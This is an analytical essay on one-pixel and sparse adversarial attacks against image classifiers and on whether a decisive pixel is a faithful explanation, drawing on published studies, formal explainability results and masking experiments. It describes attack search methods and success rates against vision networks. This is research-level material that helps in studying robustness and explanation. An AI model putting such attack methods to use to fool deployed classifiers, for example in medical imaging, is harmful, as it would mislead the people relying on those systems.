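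Su and colleagues also tried the attack on 150 larger pictures from ImageNet, using AlexNet, a network from 2012 that classified only 57% of its test pictures correctly. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the pictures, and the average confidence in the wrong answer was 22.91%, although one passage of the paper gives 5.53%. A wrong answer can win with a low probability when there are 1,000 classes, and the attack aimed only to reduce the probability of the right class, not to raise that of any particular wrong one. Morshed and colleagues attribute the fall from 68% on CIFAR-10 to 16% on ImageNet to larger inputs and richer features. That may be right, but Su and colleagues allowed the same number of network runs for a search space 50 times as large, so they may have missed more of the pixels that would have worked.

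The random search in the second row of the table changed random pixels to random colours. It succeeded on almost half the pictures with the all-convolutional network, and Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common. Estimating how common requires knowing how many changes they tried, but their paper describes 100 tries per picture in one passage and says in another that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If a fraction $p$ of all possible changes would work on a picture, $n$ random tries find at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For an even chance of success, about one change in 145 must work if there are 100 tries, or one in 115,000 if there are 80,000.

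Surveys often give success rates that differ from those in the current version of the paper, apparently because they come from earlier versions. Akhtar and Mian give 70.97% for the three networks together, with an average confidence of 97.47%, while the current version has 68.36% and 73.22%. Zhang and colleagues give 71.66% for Network in Network instead of 72.85%. The success rates differ only slightly, but the average confidence differs by about 24 percentage points. Morshed and colleagues quote 68% as the result for CIFAR-10 without mentioning that it comes from the Kaggle version, which is more misleading because the rate on the original pictures is less than half as high.

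### Why one pixel can be enough

A grey picture with $n$ pixels is a point in a space with $n$ axes, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network divides this space into regions, one or more for each answer. Changing one pixel moves the point along a line parallel to one axis, and the attack succeeds if that line enters a region with another answer. With only three pixels, the attacker could search three lines that meet at right angles at the original picture. A colour pixel has three values, so each line becomes a three-dimensional slice. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly searches a small box around the picture in all directions, while the one-pixel attacker searches very few directions but can go much further along each.

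The largest possible one-pixel change moves a picture about as far as an ordinary attack on the whole picture does. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) lists 8 out of 255 levels as a common limit for attacks that may alter every value in a CIFAR-10 picture. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 moves the picture a straight-line distance of $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$, and changing a single pixel from black to white moves it $255\sqrt{3} \approx 442$. In Su and colleagues' experiments on the small Kaggle pictures, the attack changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of between 123 and 145 levels, about half the available range.

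But a move of the same length can have very different effects in different directions. One early theory held that networks are sensitive to small changes because they behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny effects add up to a large one. In a linear model where every input value has a weight of 1 or −1, changing every value by 8 can shift the output by $8 \times 3072 = 24{,}576$, but changing a single pixel can shift it by at most $255 \times 3 = 765$, about 32 times less. Adding up tiny effects therefore can't explain the one-pixel attack, and Su and colleagues suggest that the theory may not be needed to explain networks' sensitivity. For one pixel to change the answer, the picture must lie near a boundary, or that pixel must have much more influence than most, or the network must respond to a large change in a way that can't be predicted from its response to small ones.

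Some evidence suggests that boundaries matter. Su and colleagues could easily change a network's answer from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile, as one would expect if cat pictures lie closer to the region for dogs. On the original pictures, they often changed the answer from ship to airplane but seldom from airplane to ship. They suggest that a region's shape can produce this kind of asymmetry, since pictures in a long, thin region are all close to its edge, while those in a wide region can be far from it.

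The response to large changes is also hard to predict from the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which studies attacks on several pixels, gives a bound on the error. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at one pixel and $v$ the change to that pixel, with colours scaled from 0 to 1. Then

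$$\big|\Delta m - \langle g, v\rangle\big| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the actual change in the margin, $\langle g, v\rangle$ is the change the gradient predicts, $C$ is the number of colour values per pixel, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. The prediction is reliable only if $\lambda$ is small compared with the gradient. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist attack, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on a standard network it was −0.09. These measurements come from pictures in which a search had already altered several pixels, so they may not hold exactly for an untouched picture. Still, they suggest why a search that ignores gradients can do well, and why an attribution map made from gradients may not highlight the pixel that can change the answer.

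### Following the change through the network

To find out what happens between the altered pixel and the altered answer, Vargas and Su compared a network's internal values for the original and the attacked picture. The networks in these early studies are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters across its input and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for every filter. The propagation map for layer $i$ records, at each position, the largest difference that the attack made in any of that layer's feature maps:

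$$PM_i = \max_k \big|FM_{i,k} - FM_{i,k}^{adv}\big|$$

The printed formula lacks absolute value signs, but the paper's abstract refers to absolute differences. In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and in places it was almost as large as the largest value in the original feature maps.

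This explains how a single pixel can have an effect at the far end of a deep network, but not why one pixel changes the answer and another doesn't. Some failed attacks faded before the last layer, but others spread as strongly as the successful one. In one, the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%. In another, it fell only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su averaged the maps for 318 successful attacks and for 682 failed ones. The two averages were very similar, except that the successful attacks tended to start nearer the centre of the picture and spread less evenly. Because each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, a change to almost any pixel can reach much of the final map. The answer depends on whether the combined effect favours another class, and the size of the differences doesn't show that.

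Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters by taking each successful attack and making the same change to a different pixel of the same picture. On a randomly chosen pixel, the change still worked 4.9% of the time for LeNet, a small early network, and 3.1% of the time for the ResNet. On one of the eight pixels touching the original, the rates were 33.1% and 31.3%. Position matters a great deal, but the vulnerable spot is often larger than one pixel. In the dog example, the same change in column 21 instead of column 20 might well have worked, and the explanation would have been about a different pixel.

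Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small areas a filter covers at once, rather than in individual pixels. A three-by-three-pixel filter covers any given pixel away from the edge in nine of its positions, and six of those also cover the pixel beside it. This overlap makes it plausible that neighbours share a weakness. But a filter gives each position within its area a different weight, so moving a change by one pixel usually alters the result, and about two-thirds of the moved attacks failed. Vargas and Su therefore overstate the result when they call neighbouring pixels equally vulnerable. On ResNet, the original attack succeeded on 33% of all the pictures, while the moved attack succeeded on 31.3% of only those pictures for which the original had worked, so the similar percentages don't show equal vulnerability.

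Finally, they suggest that the altered pixel distracts the network more than it deceives it, the way a magician draws attention to the wrong hand. They didn't test this hypothesis.

### Are current networks still vulnerable?

Almost all the direct evidence concerns older convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and similar attacks published between 2017 and February 2026. Most used low-resolution pictures, and almost none gave standardised measurements for vision transformers. The researchers warn against treating this gap as a sign that transformers are either safer or more vulnerable. They also advise against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different pictures, networks and goals. The weakness also affects classifiers of medical images. In one breast-tissue study they describe, changing one pixel was 91% successful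 at making a classifier lose confidence that a picture showed a dividing cell.

Sparse attacks, which alter a small fixed number of pixels, are considerably stronger than one-pixel attacks. In 2017, Su and colleagues found that changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show how attackers can build on partial success. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels would help the attacker, who may alter 20 at a time and needs at least ten helpful ones among them. An attacker with no useful information who moves to every new selection, better or worse, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, whereas one who swaps pixels at random but keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps.

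Researchers usually report the results of sparse attacks as robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack available. Pictures that it got wrong before the attack count against it, so subtracting robust accuracy from 100% overstates how often the attack changed a correct answer. Zhong and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means they learned from attacked pictures. When an attacker could alter up to 20 pixels, the network trained with a method called sAT had a robust accuracy of 36.2%, and the one trained with a variant called sTRADES had 61.7%. An attacker allowed 20 pixels can also alter just one, so a picture that withstands every 20-pixel attack also withstands every one-pixel attack. Unless the tested attacks missed something, then, no single pixel could spoil the second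 network's answer on at least 61.7% of the pictures. The true figure is probably higher, since 20 pixels give an attacker far more options than one.

Such figures depend on the attack used to obtain them, and a weak attack can make a network look much safer than it is. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it requires a new attack on the training pictures at every step, so Zhong and colleagues also tried an attack with a single step instead of 20. One of the resulting networks classified 77.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and 90.4% of those altered by the single-step attack, but its accuracy was zero against a strong combination of attacks. Zhong and colleagues attribute the failure to the single-step attack's poor choice of pixels, not to the colours it gave them. On the RobustBench networks, two established sparse attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many pictures correctly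 classified as the strong combination did, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

The same work includes a vision transformer, XCiT, trained to resist attacks on ImageNet pictures. When 50 pixels were altered, the stronger of two established attacks left 30.5% of the pictures correctly classified, and the other left 40.3%. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a picture 224 pixels wide and high, almost exactly the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. The comparison is not quite fair, because an attacker can scatter 50 pixels and colour each one separately. Still, the result shows that changing a thousandth of a picture can defeat a transformer, even one trained for robustness. How often a single pixel would be enough remains unmeasured.

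## Is a single decisive pixel a faithful explanation?

A pixel is decisive if changing it alone can change the network's answer. Whether naming a decisive pixel is a faithful explanation depends on the question. Someone puzzled by the answer "ship" in the dog example may want to know why the altered picture gets that answer, why the original gets "dog", or why the answer changed.

The pixel fully explains why the answer changed. The two pictures share 1,023 pixels and the network performs the same calculation on both, so the difference in its answers must come from the one pixel that differs. But no list of pixels could show how that pixel's colour leads to a different answer inside the network.

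The pixel only partly explains why the network answers "ship" for the altered picture. Restoring the old colour brings back "dog", so the answer depends on this pixel, but it also depends on the others. If the same pixel were given the same colour in a photograph of a frog, the network would probably still answer "frog", since even searching each original CIFAR-10 picture for a pixel and colour that change the answer usually fails. A complete explanation would also have to cover what about this dog picture lets one changed pixel switch the answer to "ship".

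The pixel explains almost nothing about why the model labels the original image "dog". It contributes only by not having the colour that the attacker later gave it. Similarly, a train may arrive on time partly because nobody pulled the emergency brake, but that does little to explain why the railway is so punctual.

### The deletion score of the altered picture

The deletion score, for which lower is better, strongly rewards a map for finding the pixel. As an illustration, suppose the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.79 for the altered picture, and the tester replaces pixels with grey one at a time. The probability falls to 0.03 as soon as the decisive pixel turns grey, and no other removal has any effect. If the map ranks the decisive pixel in position $r$, the trapezoid rule gives

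$$\text{Deletion} = 0.03 + 0.76 \times \frac{r - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1024}$$

A map that ranks the pixel first scores about 0.03, the best possible result. A map that ranks it 300th scores about 0.25, and random rankings average 0.41.

The order of the other 1,023 pixels makes no difference to the score. A map could put the decisive pixel first, rank the dog, the grass and the sky at random, and still get the best possible score. The score therefore measures whether the map found the pixel on which the change depends, but not whether it captured anything else a person might want to know about the picture. Real curves are less tidy because removing most of a picture usually affects the probabilities too, and the network may give "ship" a higher or lower probability on a blank image. But if one early removal causes most of the fall, the rest of the ranking can affect the score only slightly.

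Tests of sufficiency give the opposite result. Suppose the tester keeps only the decisive pixel and makes everything else grey. If the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.10 with or without that pixel, adding it to the grey image has no effect, even though removing it from the altered picture lowers the probability by 0.76. The insertion curve stays flat after the first step and rises only when the tester has restored enough of the dog picture for the pixel to have its effect. If the network answers "ship" for the grey image both with and without the pixel, the answer can't be attributed to the pixel.

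### Searching for the worst replacement colour

On the original photograph, even the deletion score can fail to reflect the pixel's importance. Suppose the pixel is greyish brown, and only bright yellow would change the answer to "ship". Replacing it with grey barely affects the probability of "dog", so a map that ranks it first gains almost nothing at the first step. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the pixel already has the replacement value and masking it changes nothing. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) notes that a black replacement favours bright pixels, so explanations chosen to score well can leave out a dark-coloured dog.

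Hsieh and colleagues therefore let the tester search for the most damaging change instead of choosing a colour in advance. For a set of pixels $S$, they define

$$\text{Robustness-}S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x), \;\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size. Robustness-$S$ is the size of the smallest change to the pixels in $S$ that gives a different answer. If an explanation marks the right pixels, a small change to them should be enough, so a low value is good. The tester also computes the value for all the other pixels. That value should be high, because the answer should be hard to change without touching the important pixels. To score a whole map, the tester repeats both calculations for the top $K$ pixels at several values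 of $K$ and takes the area under each curve.

This metric marks the decisive pixel in the original photograph. Suppose turning that pixel yellow takes a change of 220 levels, measured as a straight-line distance across the three colour values, and changes the answer to "ship". For most other pixels no change works, so their value is infinite. Among explanations that name only one pixel, this one may well be the best, but it does badly on the other half of the test. If the tester fixes the decisive pixel and attacks the remaining 1,023, a small change spread over all of them will usually change the answer, so the pixel again looks necessary but far from sufficient.

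The result also depends on how large a change the tester allows. Hsieh and colleagues intended small changes, whereas the one-pixel attacks on the Kaggle pictures changed each of the pixel's colour values by well over 100 levels on average. A tester who limits every value to a change of 8 levels would probably miss the decisive pixel. Explanations that include more pixels may omit it too, because changing 50 other pixels slightly can require a smaller total change than changing this one a lot.

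Finding the smallest change exactly is usually too hard, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with an attack. If the attack succeeds, the true minimum can be no larger than the change it found. If it fails, a successful change may still exist. Fel and colleagues also object to the cost, which can exceed 50,000 attacks for one explanation, and use verification instead. A verifier calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any allowed change to the picture, including changes nobody has tried. Their method, EVA, then scores a group of pixels $u$ as

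$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(\text{all pixels free}) - \overline{AO}(u \text{ frozen})$$

where $\overline{AO}$ is an upper limit on how far any allowed change could raise another class above the network's original answer. The score is high if freezing the group protects the answer. This is a different test from changing the group alone, and the decisive pixel could do poorly on it. When an attacker has hundreds of other effective ways to change the picture, freezing one pixel makes little difference, even if that pixel could change the answer by itself.

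Hsieh and colleagues also have a targeted version of their metric, in which the new answer must be one particular class. They say it explains why an example belongs to one class instead of another. In their example, a handwritten 2 would resemble a 7 if certain white pixels turned black, and a 0, 8 or 9 if certain black pixels turned white. A tester who removes pixels by making them black cannot detect the importance of pixels that are already black.

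### Contrastive sets and sufficient subsets

Researchers in formal explainability replace scores with logical conditions that a verifier can prove or disprove. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, distinguishes explanations of why a classifier gave its answer from explanations of why it did not give another. Let $v$ be the picture, $N(v)$ the network's answer, and $x$ any picture of the same size. A set of pixels $C$ is contrastive if changing pixels in $C$ alone can change the answer:

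$$\exists x: \; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin C, \;\text{ and }\; N(x) \ne N(v)$$

A set $E$ is sufficient if fixing its pixels guarantees the answer, whatever happens to the others:

$$\forall x: \; \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E, \;\text{ then }\; N(x) = N(v)$$

A contrastive set of size $k$ exists exactly when changing at most $k$ pixels can change the answer. If $C$ is a contrastive set of size $k$, then some picture $x$ with a new answer differs from $v$ only inside $C$, and so in at most $k$ pixels. Conversely, if some picture with a new answer differs from $v$ in $j \le k$ pixels, those $j$ pixels form a contrastive set. Adding any $k - j$ other pixels gives a contrastive set of size $k$, because the attacker can leave the added pixels unchanged.

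Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give essentially this proof in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. The proof establishes that some contrastive set of $k$ pixels exists, but they word the result as if it applied to any particular set of that size. Read literally, that would make every pixel decisive if one was. With $k = 1$, the result means that a one-pixel attack can succeed exactly when the picture contains a decisive pixel.

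Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, prove that every decisive pixel belongs to every sufficient subset. Suppose some sufficient subset $E$ leaves out a decisive pixel $p$. Since $p$ is decisive, we can change it alone to turn the original picture $v$ into a picture $x$ with a different answer. The two pictures agree on every pixel in $E$, so the network must give them the same answer because $E$ is sufficient, which contradicts the choice of $x$.

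The same argument shows that every sufficient subset shares at least one pixel with every contrastive set. Conversely, any set that shares a pixel with every contrastive set is sufficient. If $E$ isn't sufficient, some picture agrees with $v$ on $E$ but gets a different answer, and the pixels where it differs from $v$ form a contrastive set that shares nothing with $E$. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, state the relationship for minimal sets, meaning sets that lose their property if any pixel is removed. Each minimal sufficient subset is a minimal set that overlaps all the minimal contrastive sets, and the same is true with the two kinds exchanged.

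For example, suppose a classifier has four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs A if $x_1 = 1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, and B otherwise. For the input $(1,1,1,0)$, it outputs A.

| Set of features | What happens | Type of set |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | Changing $x_1$ to 0 gives B | Minimal contrastive |
| {2, 3} | Changing both to 0 gives B, but changing only one does not | Minimal contrastive |
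| {1, 2} | Fixing both at 1 guarantees A | Minimal sufficient |
| {1, 3} | Fixing both at 1 guarantees A | Minimal sufficient |

Feature 1 is decisive, so it belongs to both sufficient subsets. It isn't sufficient by itself, because the answer becomes B if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, so each subset also includes either feature 2 or feature 3. Feature 4 never affects the answer, so it appears in none of the minimal sets. A fixed baseline can hide a decisive feature. If a tester "removed" features by setting them to 1, removing feature 1 would have no effect because it is already 1.

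In the dog example, changing the pixel turns the answer from "dog" to "ship", and changing it back restores "dog". The pixel is therefore decisive in both pictures. It also belongs to every sufficient subset of each, because a subset is sufficient only if no change to the pixels outside it can alter the answer. So every sufficient explanation of "dog" must include this pixel, even though it explains very little about dogs.

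### Forty-seven decisive pixels in a single 7

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, searched for decisive pixels in handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Their small network had ten neurons in each layer after the input and was 92% accurate. Each hidden neuron is off if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. As long as the same neurons stay on, each output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, which makes the network much easier to analyse.

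Their tool, DeepCheck, treats one pixel's value as unknown and holds the other 783 fixed. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, to find a permitted value that changes the network's answer without switching any neuron on or off. The researchers tested every pixel in ten training pictures, one for each digit.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
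|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pixels found | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| New answer | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 or 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

In the picture of the 7, each of the 47 pixels can change the answer to 9 by itself. By Bassan and Katz's lemma, every sufficient subset for the answer "7" must contain all 47, which is 6% of the picture. The counts of decisive pixels are lower limits, because DeepCheck ignores changes that turn a neuron on or off. This example shows that a picture can have many decisive pixels, but a test of ten pictures on one small network can't show how common they are in general.

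If someone asks why the network didn't answer "9", any one of the 47 pixels is a correct reply, and none is better than the others. A person given only one can't tell that 46 others are also correct. The full list would be more informative, because Gopinath and colleagues found that decisive pixels lay on or very near the digits. Someone who saw all 47 marked on the picture might recognise which part of the 7 the network relied on.

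Even the full list may not be sufficient. In the picture of a 3, DeepCheck found one decisive pixel and then tested all 741 pairs among the 39 pixels it ranked as most important. It found 93 pairs that could change the answer. These included all 38 pairs containing the decisive pixel, because the attacker can leave the second pixel unchanged. A sufficient subset must also include at least one pixel from each of the other 55 pairs. No pixel can belong to more than 37 of these 55, so every sufficient subset needs at least two pixels besides the decisive one, and probably many more.

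Decisive pixels are much easier to find than sufficient subsets because the verifier has to vary only one pixel at a time. Bassan and Katz use the number of decisive pixels as a first lower limit on the size of a sufficient subset, then raise that limit using contrastive pairs. Only 16% of their searches for a minimal sufficient subset finished within an hour on the 100 MNIST pictures that their small network was least confident about.

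DeepCheck also shows that an attribution map may not mark the decisive pixels. Gopinath and colleagues compared three ways of ranking pixels, all based on how strongly each pixel affects the score of the network's answer. The best multiplies that effect by the pixel's value. For the image of the 7, it placed only 19 of the 47 decisive pixels among its top 39, and only 23 among its top 235. One reason is that these rankings use only the score for "7", while whether changing a pixel turns the answer into "9" also depends on how that pixel affects the score for "9".

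### Pictures that never occur

A sufficient subset of pixels must guarantee the same answer for every possible combination of the other pixels, and almost all of those combinations look like static. Someone could object that the decisive pixel belongs to every sufficient subset only because the definition includes pictures that no camera would take. Izza and Marques-Silva recognise this issue and say a researcher can consider every possible input, only inputs that satisfy explicit constraints, or only inputs drawn from a certain distribution. Their *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) defines adversarial examples that must satisfy explicit constraints.

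Huang and Marques-Silva give an example in which the sufficient subset depends on how far the features can change. Their classifier outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and 0 otherwise. At the input $(1,1,1)$ it outputs 1. If the features can take any value, the only sufficient subset is {1, 2, 3}, because raising either $x_2$ or $x_3$ far enough changes the output. But if the total change to all the features can be at most 1, then {1} is sufficient, because with $x_1$ fixed at 1 the output changes only if $x_2 + x_3$ exceeds 4, and it can't exceed 3.

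If each colour value in the dog picture could change by at most 8 levels, the pixel would probably no longer have to be in every sufficient subset. If instead only one pixel could change, but by any amount, the only minimal sufficient subset would be the set of all decisive pixels, because fixing exactly those pixels protects the answer from such changes. For the 7, that subset would be the 47 pixels plus any that DeepCheck missed. A claim of sufficiency therefore means little unless it specifies which pictures it covers.

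The objection is stronger for the original picture than for the altered one. Excluding unnatural pictures would also exclude the altered picture, even though someone made it and its answer needs explaining. The objection also doesn't affect the explanation of why the answer changed, because that explanation compares only the original and altered pictures, and both exist.

### Looking for tampering

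One could also object that the pixel would be useful to someone investigating an attack. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that different people want different things from explanations, and that a developer may want to know why a model misclassifies certain inputs.

This objection is right. For an investigator who sees a dog labelled "ship", one pixel is better than a heat map of the whole animal. The investigator already knows that something is wrong, and the pixel's coordinates show where to look. The investigator can then compare the pixel with its neighbours, restore a plausible colour and confirm that the answer returns to "dog".

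But a pixel can be decisive without anyone having tampered with it. The same pixel is decisive in the original dog picture, and the unaltered 7 had 47 decisive pixels. The pixel in the dog picture is at row 12, column 20 both before and after the attack, so to find evidence of tampering, the investigator also has to check whether its colour fits its surroundings.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

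A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different answer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a woman whose bank has refused her a loan. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank's system would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the same case, the woman might get the loan by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she has.

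The same calculation can produce both:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{des}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the new one, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $d'$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer $y_{des}$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be. Since researchers accept counterfactuals as explanations, this similarity supports treating the decisive pixel as an explanation too.

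Freiesleben argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples still differ in two ways. First, a model must misclassify an adversarial example, which is not required for a counterfactual explanation. Second, a counterfactual explanation should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be further away. He also notes that counterfactual explanations can help people understand, act on or contest a decision, whereas attackers use adversarial examples to exploit a model and defenders use them to find its weaknesses.

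Neither property rules out the pixel as a counterfactual explanation. If distance means the number of altered pixels, no picture with a different answer could be closer than one that differs in a single pixel. As for the true label, it matters which picture someone is explaining. A counterfactual for the original picture describes the altered one, which is an adversarial example because the network answers wrongly. A counterfactual for the altered picture, such as "if this pixel had been brown, the network would have answered 'dog'", describes the original, which is not an adversarial example because "dog" is correct.

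A statement about what the output depends on is equally accurate whether an attacker or an explainer found it, so the difference in purpose doesn't make the pixel unfaithful either, though it does matter for usefulness. The pixel serves two of the three uses of counterfactual explanations fairly well, because the owner of the photograph knows what to change and has a good argument for contesting an answer that depends on one pixel. It doesn't serve the third use, which is helping them understand the decision.

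In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and attribute the difference in how well they explain to meaning. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of neural networks will require ways to interpret the values in the hidden layers. Freiesleben's examples support this emphasis on meaning. He describes a counterfactual picture showing that a digit classifier relies on the lower-left line to tell a 6 from a 5, and an adversarial picture in which random dots around a 0 make the classifier answer "5". Both are correct about the classifier, but the first shows a difference people already know, that a 6 has a line there and a 5 does not.

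Even the explanation about extra pets is more informative than the one about the pixel. An applicant who learns that extra pets would have secured her loan can tell that something is wrong with the bank's system, because she knows that owning pets has little to do with repaying debts. She could also guess that extra pets would help other applicants get loans. Someone told the colour of the pixel in row 12, column 20 has no similar knowledge to draw on.

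## Do unaltered images also yield faithful explanations that people cannot read?

Explanations can be as unreadable for unaltered images as they are for one-pixel attacks. Researchers have found such explanations for ordinary photographs in which every marked pixel keeps its original colour. Most of this work looks for a few pixels that can produce the answer by themselves, rather than for decisive pixels.

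### Masking a picture until a few pixels remain

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, explain an answer with a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $c$ is the network's answer for the whole picture, $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. Formal sufficiency is much stricter, because it requires the answer to stay the same whatever values those pixels take, not just the average colour.

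Nobody can check every set of pixels, so Carter and colleagues use backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurts the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

The restored pixels are the explanation. In the photograph of two ships, masking any one of the four patches leaves the confidence at 0.9, so the patches tie at the first step. If the search masks the left hull, it can then mask the left funnel too, leaving the right ship. Breaking the tie differently could leave the left ship. Each explanation leaves out the other ship, even though either ship is sufficient.

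This search takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a picture of 1,024 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. For large pictures, Carter and colleagues therefore use the gradient to rank the remaining pixels and mask 100 at a time. They still run the network to confirm that the result is sufficient, although it may contain more pixels than necessary.

### What networks and people recognise in 51 pixels

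With a threshold of 99%, the subsets for three CIFAR-10 networks averaged only 22 to 26 pixels. For their main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept the last 51 pixels (5%) of every picture. They also trained new networks on these reduced pictures and repeated the experiment with 51 random pixels. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
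|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Whole | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Whole | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The networks trained on whole pictures did about as well on the selected pixels as on whole pictures, and were slightly more confident on average. This is partly by design, since the search keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's original answer, right or wrong. Surprisingly, it needs very few pixels, and they look like scattered dots to a person.

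Four volunteers tried to name the class of 100 pictures reduced in this way. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people shown whole pictures. With 30% of the pixels they averaged 40.0%, and with half of them 68.2%. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the volunteers beat chance, since blue hints at an airplane, a ship or a bird. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 19%.

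The networks had classified all 100 pictures correctly, so the volunteers' score also measures how often they could work out the network's answer from the explanation alone. In practice, a person would also see the whole picture and could guess the answer from that. The experiment shows that people can't read the subsets, but it doesn't measure whether the subsets help someone who also sees the whole picture predict the network's answer.

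The comparison with the networks is also less fair than it looks, because the search chose pixels to suit one particular network. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting values, classified only 25.8% of those subsets correctly. ResNet20 got 29.2% right and VGG16 got 27.5%. The volunteers saw a different selection of pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people did only a little worse than the second ResNet18. A difference between human and machine vision therefore can't fully explain why the subsets are unreadable.

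Carter and colleagues found similar subsets for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For these two models they give example pictures but no accuracy figures, which shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

The subsets may have one use even for someone who can't read them. Correct answers had larger subsets on average than wrong ones, so a person could learn a little about whether to trust an answer by counting the pixels in its subset. One would expect the opposite pattern, since the network was less confident in its wrong answers and so should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

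### Did the network use these pixels?

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues examined Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies 77.2% of whole pictures correctly. On average, 9.1% of a picture was enough to keep the network's confidence at 90%, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Given only the best tenth of each picture's pixels, it still classified 73.9% of pictures correctly, but the accuracy of another network, ResNet50, fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Many of the pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, the pixels clustered along the borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

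Their other results weaken that conclusion. The faster, gradient-based search also found subsets near the edges of CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas the original search had put most of them elsewhere. The original search placed ResNet20's subsets along the bottom border, but only because of how it broke ties. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient, whichever search found it. That is true, but if two searches find sufficient pixels in different places, neither location shows where the network normally gets its evidence.

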